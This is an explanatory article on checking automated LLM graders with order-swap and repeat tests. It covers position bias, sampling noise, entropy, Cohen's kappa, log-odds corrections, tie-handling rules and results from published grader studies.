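# Order-Swapping and Repeated Sampling as Checks on Automated Graders and Measures of Semantic Uncertainty

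## Automated graders and the two ways they err

An automated grader is a language model that scores or compares responses, usually ones written by other language models. Many papers call it an LLM (large language model) judge. A grader's verdict, the label or score that one call returns, can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses. A grader that picks the first of two responses as better may pick the other when their order is swapped. It may also change its verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt again.

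Evaluators use both facts as inexpensive checks. In a swap test, they grade the same pair in both orders and compare the two verdicts. In a repeat test, they grade an identical prompt several times and check how consistent the verdicts are. Neither test requires knowing the right answer, which explains much of their appeal but also limits what they can reveal.

Automated graders came into use because many open-ended questions have no answer key that a program could check, and human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using a benchmark of 80 questions. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe graders now used to measure model performance, supply rewards or feedback during training, and label data. Leaderboards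 also depend on graders. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis has a judge panel compare models' work in pairs on 220 tasks and converts the results into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. Grading errors misplace models on leaderboards, but they can do more lasting damage in training, where the model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly favours.

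### Pairwise and pointwise grading

In pairwise grading, the grader receives a question and two responses and selects the better one, or a tie if the prompt allows it. In pointwise grading, it receives one response and returns a score, say from 1 to 10, or a pass/fail label. Either kind of prompt can include a reference solution, as Zheng and colleagues did for mathematics problems.

Each format has drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing every pair of 20 models on one question takes 190 verdicts, while pointwise grading takes 20 scores. But Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two responses, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the evaluator changes the grader model. Some benchmarks combine the two formats. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style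 work, Artificial Analysis uses pass/fail checks to test whether a model followed its instructions and reached the right conclusions, and pairwise comparisons to decide which model's analysis and presentation are better.

The grading format also determines which checks an evaluator can run. A repeat test works for both formats. A swap test needs two responses, so it works only for pairwise grading, where the grader may have a position bias, meaning that it tends to favour the response in a given slot regardless of content.

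### Why the same prompt can return different verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software samples one, meaning that it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If a grader is about to name a winner, and the token "A" has probability 0.7 and "B" has 0.3, ten calls with the same prompt will return, on average, seven verdicts for A and three for B. Many graders write out their reasoning before the verdict. Sampling then affects the reasoning too, and different lines of argument may lead to different verdicts.

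*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a grading call as a random mapping from the question, the two responses, the prompt template and the settings (including the order of the responses) to one of the possible verdicts. A single verdict is one draw from a probability distribution and does not show how lopsided that distribution is.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. With only two options, a temperature of T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. The example's probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 becomes about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.60 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so a grader that answers with a single token returns A every time. A repeat test would then show perfect consistency, even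 though the underlying preference for A is no stronger.

Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output from a model hosted on a provider's servers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at Thinking Machines sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When they changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic,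 all 1,000 texts matched. Rounding differences are more likely to affect a grader that reasons at length than one that replies with one word, because a long reply contains hundreds of tokens that they could change.

The question no longer matters for several leading models, because users can't set their temperature. Anthropic tells developers that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs", and its Opus models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any value other than the default. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says that requests must omit temperature and the option that returns token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can't be turned off. An evaluator who uses such a model as a grader can't read a figure like 0.7 directly and has to estimate it by calling the grader repeatedly.

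### Random and systematic error

Suppose that A is the better response and the grader picks it in 70% of identical calls. The other 30% are wrong, and they occur at random. Making more calls and taking the majority verdict reduces this random error. With 11 independent calls, the majority verdict would be right about 92% of the time.

Now suppose the grader names A in only 30% of calls. The verdicts vary exactly as much as before, but they now favor the wrong answer, and the majority of 11 calls would be right only about 8% of the time. This error is systematic, meaning it recurs in the same direction, so repeated calls do not average it out and instead make the wrong answer look more certain.

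Systematic error can also affect a whole set of items. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The grader accepted 10.4% of the points missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so its totals were almost half a point too high on average. Grading more answers of the same kind would make the average steadier, but it would still be too high.

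Whether an error looks random or systematic depends partly on what the evaluator varies. Suppose a grader is biased towards the answer shown first. If the evaluator always puts A first, A gets the same advantage in every call, and repeating the call will not expose the bias. If the evaluator shuffles the order before each call, the bias helps A in some calls and B in others, so it shows up as disagreement among the verdicts. A swap test varies the order on purpose to expose this bias.

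### Reliability and validity

The standard terms for these problems come from measurement theory, which social scientists developed for instruments such as tests and surveys. A grader is reliable if its verdicts are consistent, and valid if they are right. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

Reliability does not imply validity. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the extreme case of a grader that always picks the first slot. It would score perfectly on any repeat test while ignoring the content of both responses. A swap test would catch this grader, but not one that always picks the longer response, because swapping the order doesn't change which response is longer.

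Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, say that a valid grader must keep its verdict when an edit leaves a response's quality unchanged, and change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. Swapping and repeating don't affect quality, so both tests check only the first condition. Zhu argues that the repeat test is narrower still, because agreement across repeated samples of one prompt measures only sampling noise. An evaluator needs items with trusted labels to find out how often a grader is right.

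Such labels are easiest to defend when a question has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or code. For taste or helpfulness, evaluators usually compare the grader with human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues caution that human ratings in this field are often based on vague instructions and inconsistent definitions, so a grader may agree with the raters without measuring what its users care about.

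An unreliable grader limits how accurate any single verdict can be. If its verdicts on an item split 60/40, a single verdict is right at most 60% of the time, no matter how sound the grader's judgement is on average.

### Entropy and Cohen's kappa

Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory, expresses in one number how widely a probability distribution is spread over its possible outcomes. Measured in bits, it is

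H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the outcomes and p is the probability of each. A grader that splits 50/50 between two responses has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. For a 90/10 split, the two terms are 0.9 × 0.152 and 0.1 × 3.322, which add up to 0.47 bits. A grader that always returns the same verdict has an entropy of 0. Where ties are allowed there are three outcomes, and the maximum rises to about 1.58 bits.

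Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which outcome each one belongs to, so a grader that names the better response in 70% of calls has the same entropy as one that names it in 30%. Low entropy therefore indicates consistency, and an evaluator has to check accuracy separately. For free-text answers, researchers compute entropy over meanings instead of exact wordings and call it semantic entropy. A grader with a fixed set of labels needs less grouping by meaning, since "A" and "Response A is better" plainly count as one outcome.

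Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. The two sets may come from a grader and a person, from two graders, or from two runs of one grader. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate to expect if the two raters assigned their labels independently, each with its usual frequency. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

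Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa when one label is common. Suppose a person and a grader each pass 90 of 100 responses and fail 10. They agree on 84 passes and 4 failures, so raw agreement is 88%. By chance, they would both pass a response 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.33. This low value reflects the grader's failure to catch six of the ten responses that the person failed. A grader that passed everything would have 90% raw agreement with this person and a kappa of 0.

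Published figures show similar gaps. On MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, Norman and colleagues found that a grader whose raw agreement with human labels is 85% has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction probably explains only part of that difference, since it would lower 85% to about 0.78 if the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common. The 85% figure also excludes items that people labelled as ties, which are likely to be among the harder ones to match.

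### One pair in two orders

In an invented example, a grader compares two responses, A and B, to the same question and must choose one. It chooses A with probability 0.88 when A comes first and 0.27 when A comes second.

| Order of the responses | Probability of preferring A | Probability of preferring B | Probability of picking the first slot | Entropy of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.53 bits |
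| B first, A second | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 bits |

An evaluator who repeated the comparison only with A first would see A win almost nine times in ten and might conclude that the grader was fairly sure A was better. With B first, the same evaluator would see B win nearly three times in four and might conclude that the grader favored B.

If order had no effect, the two probabilities of preferring A would be equal, and if sampling had no effect, each would be 0 or 1. Neither is true here. The grader picks the first slot more often than not in both orders, which points to position bias. But it picks that slot more often when A is in it, which suggests that the content of the responses also affects its choice. Neither row of the table is enough to tell whether the grader is unsure which response is better, biased towards the first slot, or both, because each row mixes the grader's assessment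 of the responses with the effect of their position.

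## What swapping the order of two responses cancels and what it leaves

A swap test compares the two rows of that table. If the evaluator knows the probabilities in both rows, they can use a simple model to separate the effect of content from the effect of position. Usually the evaluator has only one verdict from each order, which is much weaker evidence, and must decide what to do when the two verdicts disagree.

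### The procedure and its outcomes

In the first of the test's two prompts, response A fills slot 1 and response B fills slot 2. In the second, the evaluator swaps the responses but keeps everything else the same, including the instructions and slot labels. The grader answers each prompt in a separate call so that its first verdict cannot influence its second. Each verdict names a slot, which the evaluator maps back to a response. A verdict of "1" means A in the first prompt and B in the second, so a grader that returns "1" both times has given contradictory verdicts.

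A grader that must choose a winner can produce four outcomes. The last column gives their probabilities for the example above, assuming the two calls are independent.

| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | A twice | 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 |
| Slot 2 | Slot 1 | B twice | 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.09 |
| Slot 1 | Slot 1 | First slot twice | 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64 |
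| Slot 2 | Slot 2 | Second slot twice | 0.12 × 0.27 = 0.03 |

The swap disagreement rate is the sum of the last two rows, about 68% before rounding.

Each slot has a position in the prompt and a label, such as "Assistant A", and swapping two responses changes both. Zheng and colleagues separated the effects of position and label by renaming the assistants. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot on 75.0% of pairs with the original names and 11.2% with the new ones. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a preference for a name. A swap test balances both effects but does not show which one is affecting the grader.

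When a grader can also declare a tie, each verdict has three options, so the verdicts from the two orders can combine in nine ways. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into four groups: the same response wins twice, the same slot wins twice (a strict reversal), both orders produce a tie, or only one does. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, states that a stable grader's verdicts for A or B should reverse after the swap, and its ties should remain ties.

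Researchers differ on whether to count a disagreement when the grader declares a tie in only one order. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, define a conflict rate that counts every pair whose two results differ, including pairs with a win in one order and a tie in the other. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, also count these pairs. They code each verdict as 1, 0 or −1 and check whether the swap reverses its sign. A rate that counts only changes from one winner to the other leaves these pairs out.

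Whether a tie option appears to make a grader more consistent can depend on whether a tie in only one order counts as disagreement. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare summaries of science news, with the article placed before the summaries. Adding a tie option cut strict reversals from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs. But the grader returned a tie in exactly one order on another 26.4%, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

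Ties also change how much agreement to expect by chance. Without ties, a grader that picks a slot at random agrees with itself on half of all swaps. *mimeo* (2026) points out that 50% is no longer the right benchmark when ties are possible, because the chance rate then depends on how often the grader uses each verdict. A grader that randomly declares a tie 80% of the time and picks each slot 10% of the time agrees with itself on 66% of swaps. If it gives all three verdicts equally often, it agrees on 33%. A consistency of 60% could therefore be worse than chance for one grader and well above it for another.

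### Separating preference from position

The usual model works in log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The logistic function, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts log-odds back into a probability. Let q be the quality gap between A and B as the grader assesses it, and b its preference for the first slot. Then

P(A preferred when A is first) = s(q + b)

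P(A preferred when A is second) = s(q − b).

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this model for automated graders and credit its order term to 1977 work on paired comparisons. A negative b means a preference for the second slot. A bias towards longer responses, which swapping leaves unchanged, is part of q.

The running example has q = 0.5 and b = 1.5. With A first, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which gives a probability of s(2) = 0.88. With A second, they are 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which gives s(−1) = 0.27. An evaluator who knows both probabilities can convert them back to log-odds, then recover q as their average, 0.5, and b as half their difference, 1.5. Without a slot preference, the grader would choose A with probability s(0.5) = 0.62.

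Averaging the two probabilities directly gives (0.88 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.575. A is still ahead, but its margin over an even split shrinks from 0.12 to 0.075. Cai and colleagues prove that whenever b is not zero and the responses differ in quality, averaging probabilities keeps the same winner but pulls the preference towards one half. This happens because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends. A strong slot preference pushes the two probabilities onto the flatter parts, where a given quality gap changes them less.

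Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, give a rule of thumb for the loss. Let D be the probability that the grader picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. When two responses are close in quality, averaging over both orders multiplies the grader's measured sensitivity to quality by about 1 − D². In the running example D is 0.64, so about 60% of the sensitivity remains. A grader that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time keeps only about 36%. Liu and colleagues tested the rule on prompts they had not used to estimate the slot preferences, and across 15 graders the observed values averaged 1.03 times the predicted ones.

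The shrinkage matters most when an evaluator compares or combines graders. If the evaluator gives less weight to graders that seem insensitive to quality, a grader with strong position bias loses influence even if it distinguishes good responses from bad ones well. The shrinkage can also distort rankings. Many leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model one score and treats the gap between two scores as the log-odds of winning. Cai and colleagues show that order-averaged probabilities generally do not fit any such set of scores exactly, but they note that the error may be small.

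The right correction for a shrunken margin depends on how position affects the verdict. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models favour text written by other models, describes a different mechanism. For example, a model might pick the first item regardless of content 80% of the time and choose on content the other 20%, favouring machine-written text in 90% of those content-based choices. It would then choose the machine-written text 98% of the time when that text came first and 18% when it came second. The average across both orders is 58%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 77%, still well short of 90%. All three figures (58%, 77% and 90%) favour the machine-written text, so the winner depends much less on the assumed mechanism than the margin does.

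Log-odds averaging also needs probabilities. A single verdict is not enough, because treating it as a probability of 0 or 1 would make its log-odds infinite. If the provider does not reveal token probabilities, an evaluator can call the grader many times in each order or estimate b from many pairs together. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) does the latter, deriving one bias term from the grader's average probability of choosing the first slot, which avoids a second call on each pair. Both this method and Cai and colleagues' model assume that a grader's slot preference is the same for every pair.

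### Bias and noise in a single swap

A grader without any position bias can fail a swap test. If it picks A with probability 0.7 in either order and the calls are independent, its two verdicts will differ on 42% of swaps (0.7 × 0.3 for A then B, plus 0.3 × 0.7 for B then A). Feng and colleagues describe their measure of swap inconsistency as reflecting both position bias and the grader's randomness.

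If a grader has no order bias and prefers one response with probability p, noise alone makes its verdicts in the two orders disagree at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use this limit to argue that the 55.4% reversal rate in their panel of open-weight graders must include a systematic effect of order. A rate below 50% could come from noise, an order effect, or both.

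The direction of the disagreements carries more information. An unbiased grader is as likely to pick the first slot in both orders as the second slot in both orders (21% each in the example with p = 0.7), but a biased grader is not. The first rate minus the second equals the probability of preferring A when A is shown first minus the probability when A is shown second. In the running example, the rates differ by 0.64 − 0.03 = 0.61, and the probabilities by 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61. This holds even when the two calls are not independent, because swaps in which A wins both times add the same amount to both probabilities and cancel in the difference. But each swap gives only one of four outcomes, so the evaluator needs many swaps to estimate these rates.

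A repeat test supplies the missing measure of noise. If the evaluator grades the pair twice with A first, the two verdicts in the running example disagree 21% of the time. With B first they disagree 39% of the time. The average is 30%, against 68% for verdicts from opposite orders. For independent calls, a little algebra shows that this excess always equals the square of the difference between the order-specific probabilities:

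swap disagreement − average same-order disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of preferring A when it is first and second. Here the excess is 0.37, which is 0.61 squared.

Two studies compared the effect of reordering options with the variation between repeated runs, though in models that answer questions rather than grade responses. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of demographic bias, changing the order of the options altered between 38% and 73% of choices. Rerunning the audit with a different random seed changed about 0.5%, so noise explains almost none of the order effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) asked three closed models multiple-choice questions and compared two calls in the same order with two calls in different orders. For two of the models, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as repeating the question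 in the same order, so a swap test alone could have made them look sensitive to order.

The baseline has to come from the same grader and settings, and it measures only noise. Norman and colleagues found severe position bias in two graders whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable.

### What to do when the orders disagree

Evaluators use several rules to turn a swapped pair into a result, and the choice of rule affects the win rate. The table shows some of these rules applied to many pairs like the running example, where the preference without slot bias is 0.62.

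| Rule | Average calls per pair | Win rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| A always first, no swap | 1 | 0.88 |
| B always first, no swap | 1 | 0.27 |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie worth half a win | 2 | 0.575 |
| Both orders, a third call in random order settles disagreements | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| Both orders, disagreements discarded | 2 | 0.73 |
| Swap repeated until the orders agree | 6.2 | 0.73 |

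Zheng and colleagues declare a response the winner only if it wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. In the example, A wins 24% of pairs, B wins 9% and the rest are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's score is 0.575, the same shrunken margin as averaging the probabilities gives.

Counting reversed pairs as ties is easiest to defend if a grader defaults to one position when it judges the responses about equally good. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which asked models to choose between outcomes instead of grading text, supports this explanation. Scoring "always the first" and "always the second" as a 50–50 preference made the models' other choices easier to predict. But a reversal does not prove indifference. In the running example, the grader prefers A, and the tie rule hides this on most pairs. Awuni and colleagues warn that, in their own data, turning reversed pairs into ties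 cancels position-following but also discards any real preference on those pairs.

Wang and colleagues keep more information by having the grader score both responses in each call. Their method, balanced position calibration, collects k pairs of scores in each order, averages all 2k scores for each response, and picks the response with the higher average. Suppose A gets 9 and B gets 6 when A is first, while B gets 8 and A gets 7 when B is first. The verdicts conflict, but A wins because it averages 8 and B averages 7. If being first adds the same number of points to any response, the bonus cancels exactly because each response is first equally often. It cancels only partly if one response already deserves 10 out of 10 and so cannot gain points.

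Wang and colleagues compared three calls in each order with six calls in one randomly chosen order, which cost the same. On 80 questions, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human annotators was 62.5% using both orders and 60.9% using one. ChatGPT's agreement was 58.7% using both orders and 55.6% using one. Each difference amounts to fewer than three questions.

Verdicts that include the strength of a preference can serve the same purpose. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the grader for the Arena-Hard benchmark, codes each verdict from −2 to 2, averages the scores from the two orders, and uses the sign of the average to decide the result. A strong win (+2) and a slight loss (−1) average to +0.5, which counts as a win.

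Naming a winner from an average changes what the win rate means. In the example, if the evaluator knows the probabilities exactly, the average always favours A, so A would win 100% of such pairs. The win rate is then the share of pairs whose average favours A, however slightly, rather than the share of calls that A wins.

Averaging probabilities over both orders does not reliably improve accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the accuracy of 18 graders using one order and using the average of both. After correction for the number of graders tested, only Gemini 3 Flash improved significantly, by 6.1 points on one set of pairs. Averaging can correct an error caused by the slot, but if q has the wrong sign, the average still favours the wrong response.

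A third call can break a tie, but if its order is fixed, it brings back the bias that the swap was meant to cancel. In the example, A's win rate becomes 0.83 if A is always first in the deciding call and 0.42 if B is always first. A random order gives 0.63, which is close to the bias-free 0.62 only because of the numbers chosen here. Making more calls in both orders gradually turns a small preference into a near-certain win. With 50 calls in each order, A would take the majority on about 96% of pairs.

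**Discarding inconsistent pairs.** In the example, keeping only consistent pairs leaves 32% of the data, and A wins 73% of what remains. Under the model, the odds that A wins in both orders rather than losing in both are the product of its odds in each order. This cancels b but counts q twice, giving s(2 × 0.5) = 0.73. Discarding therefore exaggerates A's margin, whereas counting inconsistent pairs as ties shrinks it. Repeating the swap until the two verdicts agree has the same effect as discarding and takes about six calls per pair.

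Discarding also skews the remaining sample toward pairs with a large quality gap. With b still at 1.5, a pair with a gap of q = 3 is kept 81% of the time, against 32% for the pair in the example. The rule therefore favours a model that tends to win the clear cases over one that tends to win the close ones.

### Both orders or a random order

An evaluator can grade each pair once in a random order instead of grading it twice. Zheng and colleagues call this the more aggressive option and say it can work at a large scale. Across many pairs like the example, the slot would favour A in half the calls and B in the other half, and A's expected win rate would be 0.575, the same as for averaging or calling ties. Liu and colleagues show that the loss of sensitivity is also the same, so randomisation removes the net advantage of a slot without restoring the margin.

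Random assignment tends to balance the orders better when there are more pairs. If a fair coin decides the order for each of 80 pairs, the share with A first will usually fall within 11 percentage points of one half. In the example, an 11-point imbalance would move A's win rate by almost 7 points. With 1,000 pairs, the share will usually fall within 3 points of one half, and a 3-point imbalance would move the win rate by about 2 points. The evaluator can avoid this imbalance by assigning each order to exactly half of the pairs.

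Keeping the order fixed or nearly fixed is riskier. When Cai and colleagues had only 5% of pairs appear in swapped order, a pooled ranking that ignored order predicted held-out human preferences markedly worse, while their model with a term for position remained stable. The model could estimate that term because some comparisons still appeared in both orders.

Randomising the order does not remove position bias from the verdict on an individual pair. For a pair like the example, the grader still picks A 88% of the time if the coin puts A first and 27% if it puts A second. This may not matter for a leaderboard that reports only averages, but it does when someone uses each verdict separately, for example as a training label. A single call also cannot show whether the order decided the result, so an evaluator who wants to know which verdicts depend on the order has to run both orders on at least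 some pairs.

### Opposite biases on different pairs

A slot preference averaged over a whole benchmark can be near zero even if order strongly affects most verdicts. Suppose half the pairs match the example, with b = 1.5, and the grader favours the second slot just as strongly on the other half, with b = −1.5. In the first half, the grader picks the first slot twice on 64% of pairs and the second slot twice on 3%, and these rates are reversed in the second half. Overall, the two rates are equal and the net slot preference is zero, but the grader still picks a different response after 68% of swaps, as in the example.

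Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found a pattern that could produce such a mixture. They studied choice tasks such as hiring, rather than grading, and models tended to favour the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were weak. If graders do the same, a benchmark with both strong and weak responses could show little net bias.

Data from Zarei and colleagues suggest that a grader can have little net preference for either position and still often reverse its verdict when the order is swapped. With the summaries placed before the article and no tie option, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 11.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 12.3%. The net preference was one percentage point, but the verdict reversed on 23.7% of pairs. Some of those reversals are noise. When the researchers repeated identical calls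 on 50 of the 200 articles, 14.9% of verdicts changed, while the swap disagreement rate on the same articles ranged from 20.7% to 26.0% across three runs.

The excess over noise is therefore between about 6 and 11 points. If the calls were independent, this excess is the average of (p₁ − p₂)² over the pairs. Squares are never negative, so order effects in opposite directions add to the average instead of cancelling. Its square root gives a typical order effect of 0.24 to 0.33 per pair, far larger than the net preference of one point (0.01).

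A single position term fitted to such data would be near zero and correct almost nothing. Averaging both orders of each pair would still balance the two positions, because it does not require the bias to be the same for every pair.

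## How strongly order affects graders' verdicts

In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that the order of two responses could change most of a grader's verdicts. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare chatbot answers to 80 questions in both orders, with instructions not to let the order affect their judgement. When the answers came from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, which were closely matched, swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of questions and ChatGPT's on 82.5%. When they came from Vicuna-13B and the much weaker Alpaca-13B, the figures were 5.0% for GPT-4 and 52.5% for ChatGPT.

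An evaluator who ran only one order could have reported very different results depending on which order they chose. With ChatGPT as the grader, Vicuna-13B won 2.5% of its comparisons with ChatGPT when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. With GPT-4 as the grader, the effect reversed, and Vicuna-13B won 51.3% when its answers came first and 23.8% when they came second.

Zheng and colleagues deliberately made their test difficult. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 MT-Bench questions twice and had three graders compare the two answers, which were similar and sometimes indistinguishable even to people.

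| Grader | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, favoured the first slot in this test but the second slot in Wang and colleagues' test. The two teams used different prompts and answers, and either difference could have changed which slot the model favoured.

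### Twenty-one graders in 2026

Norman and colleagues made a much larger and more recent set of measurements in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders from nine providers. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labeled for correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. They set the temperature to 0 for every call and turned off or tightly limited built-in reasoning where they could.

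Position bias on MT-Bench, measured as the distance between 0.5 and the share of calls in which the first slot won, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. In repeat and swap tests on 17 of the graders, the median swap disagreement rate was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench. The table shows seven of these graders. Repeat agreement is a chance-corrected coefficient similar to Cohen's kappa, and 1 means perfect agreement.

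| Grader | Position bias, MT-Bench | Repeat agreement, MT-Bench | Swap disagreement, MT-Bench | Swap disagreement, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.935 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
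| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Norman and colleagues' main warning concerns Qwen 3 8B, in the last row. Its repeat agreement was almost perfect and the highest of any grader, but it also had the strongest position bias. Repeating one order cannot reveal such a bias, because it pushes every repeat in the same direction.

The position bias figure of 0.192 seems inconsistent with Qwen 3 8B's swap disagreement rate on MT-Bench, which was 18.9%. If a grader always named a winner, its bias on this measure would be half the difference between how often it picks the first slot in both orders and how often it picks the second slot in both orders. A bias of 0.192 would then require a disagreement rate of at least 38%. Ties may explain the mismatch. A grader that declares a tie in 20% of calls and splits the rest evenly names the first slot in only 40% of calls, which would count as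 a bias of 0.10 despite the even split.

The swap results support the warning without relying on that measure. On MT-Bench, a single run of Qwen 3 8B matched the majority of its repeated runs on 99.5% of items, so there was almost no noise, but swapping the order of the responses still changed nearly a fifth of its verdicts.

Norman and colleagues caution that graders allowed to reason at length might behave differently. Their results may therefore not apply to the newest models, some of which do not let users turn reasoning off.

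### Summaries and advertisements

Later in 2026, several studies tested graders on candidates that were much more alike, and most of the rates were higher. Zarei and colleagues had four graders compare summaries of 200 science news articles, after adjusting every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. When the graders had to choose a winner, the swap disagreement rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. For some graders, random variation between calls explains little of this effect. GPT-4o-mini, for example, changed 1.6% of its verdicts between identical calls but reversed its verdict on 45% to 47% of pairs after a swap.

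The position a grader favoured depended on where the article was. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after them, those figures were 7% and about 26%. Across four graders and both layouts, the grader more often favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations.

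Adding an "equal" option usually had the same mixed effect as in the GPT-5-mini example from the previous section. It reduced changes from one winner to the other in seven of the eight combinations but increased total disagreement in six. The option can affect a grader that almost never chooses it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

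Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement more reliably by combining the tie option with a written assessment. The grader first described each summary separately, without naming a winner, and then compared the two on four criteria. Together, the two changes cut total disagreement by 44% to 65% relative to criterion-by-criterion grading without them. But the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, while 51% to 67% were ties in both orders. The study had no human labels, so it is unknown how many of those ties were correct.

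*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate slot preference for each of three graders by combining their verdicts in both orders with human labels. The pairs came from SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. By these estimates, all three graders preferred the second slot, but to very different degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

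The fitted values imply that, leaving ties aside, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 55%. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash estimate is compatible with no slot preference.

In *LLMAdBench*, eight graders compared two versions of a response that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Graders could declare a tie, and declaring one in only one order counted as a disagreement. The most stable grader had an average swap disagreement rate of 24.4%, and the mean across all eight was 31.4%. The mean was 28.9% when the advertisement was labeled as sponsored and 33.9% when it was not. The eight graders included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both had rates below 4% in Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench test.

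### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The rate for a single grader can vary greatly with the task and the protocol, as it did for GPT-4o-mini, so these later figures do not show that graders became less stable during 2026.

| Task and protocol for GPT-4o-mini | Source | Swap disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, MT-Bench | Norman and colleagues | 12.7% |
| Answers with a correctness label, JudgeBench | Norman and colleagues | 38.0% |
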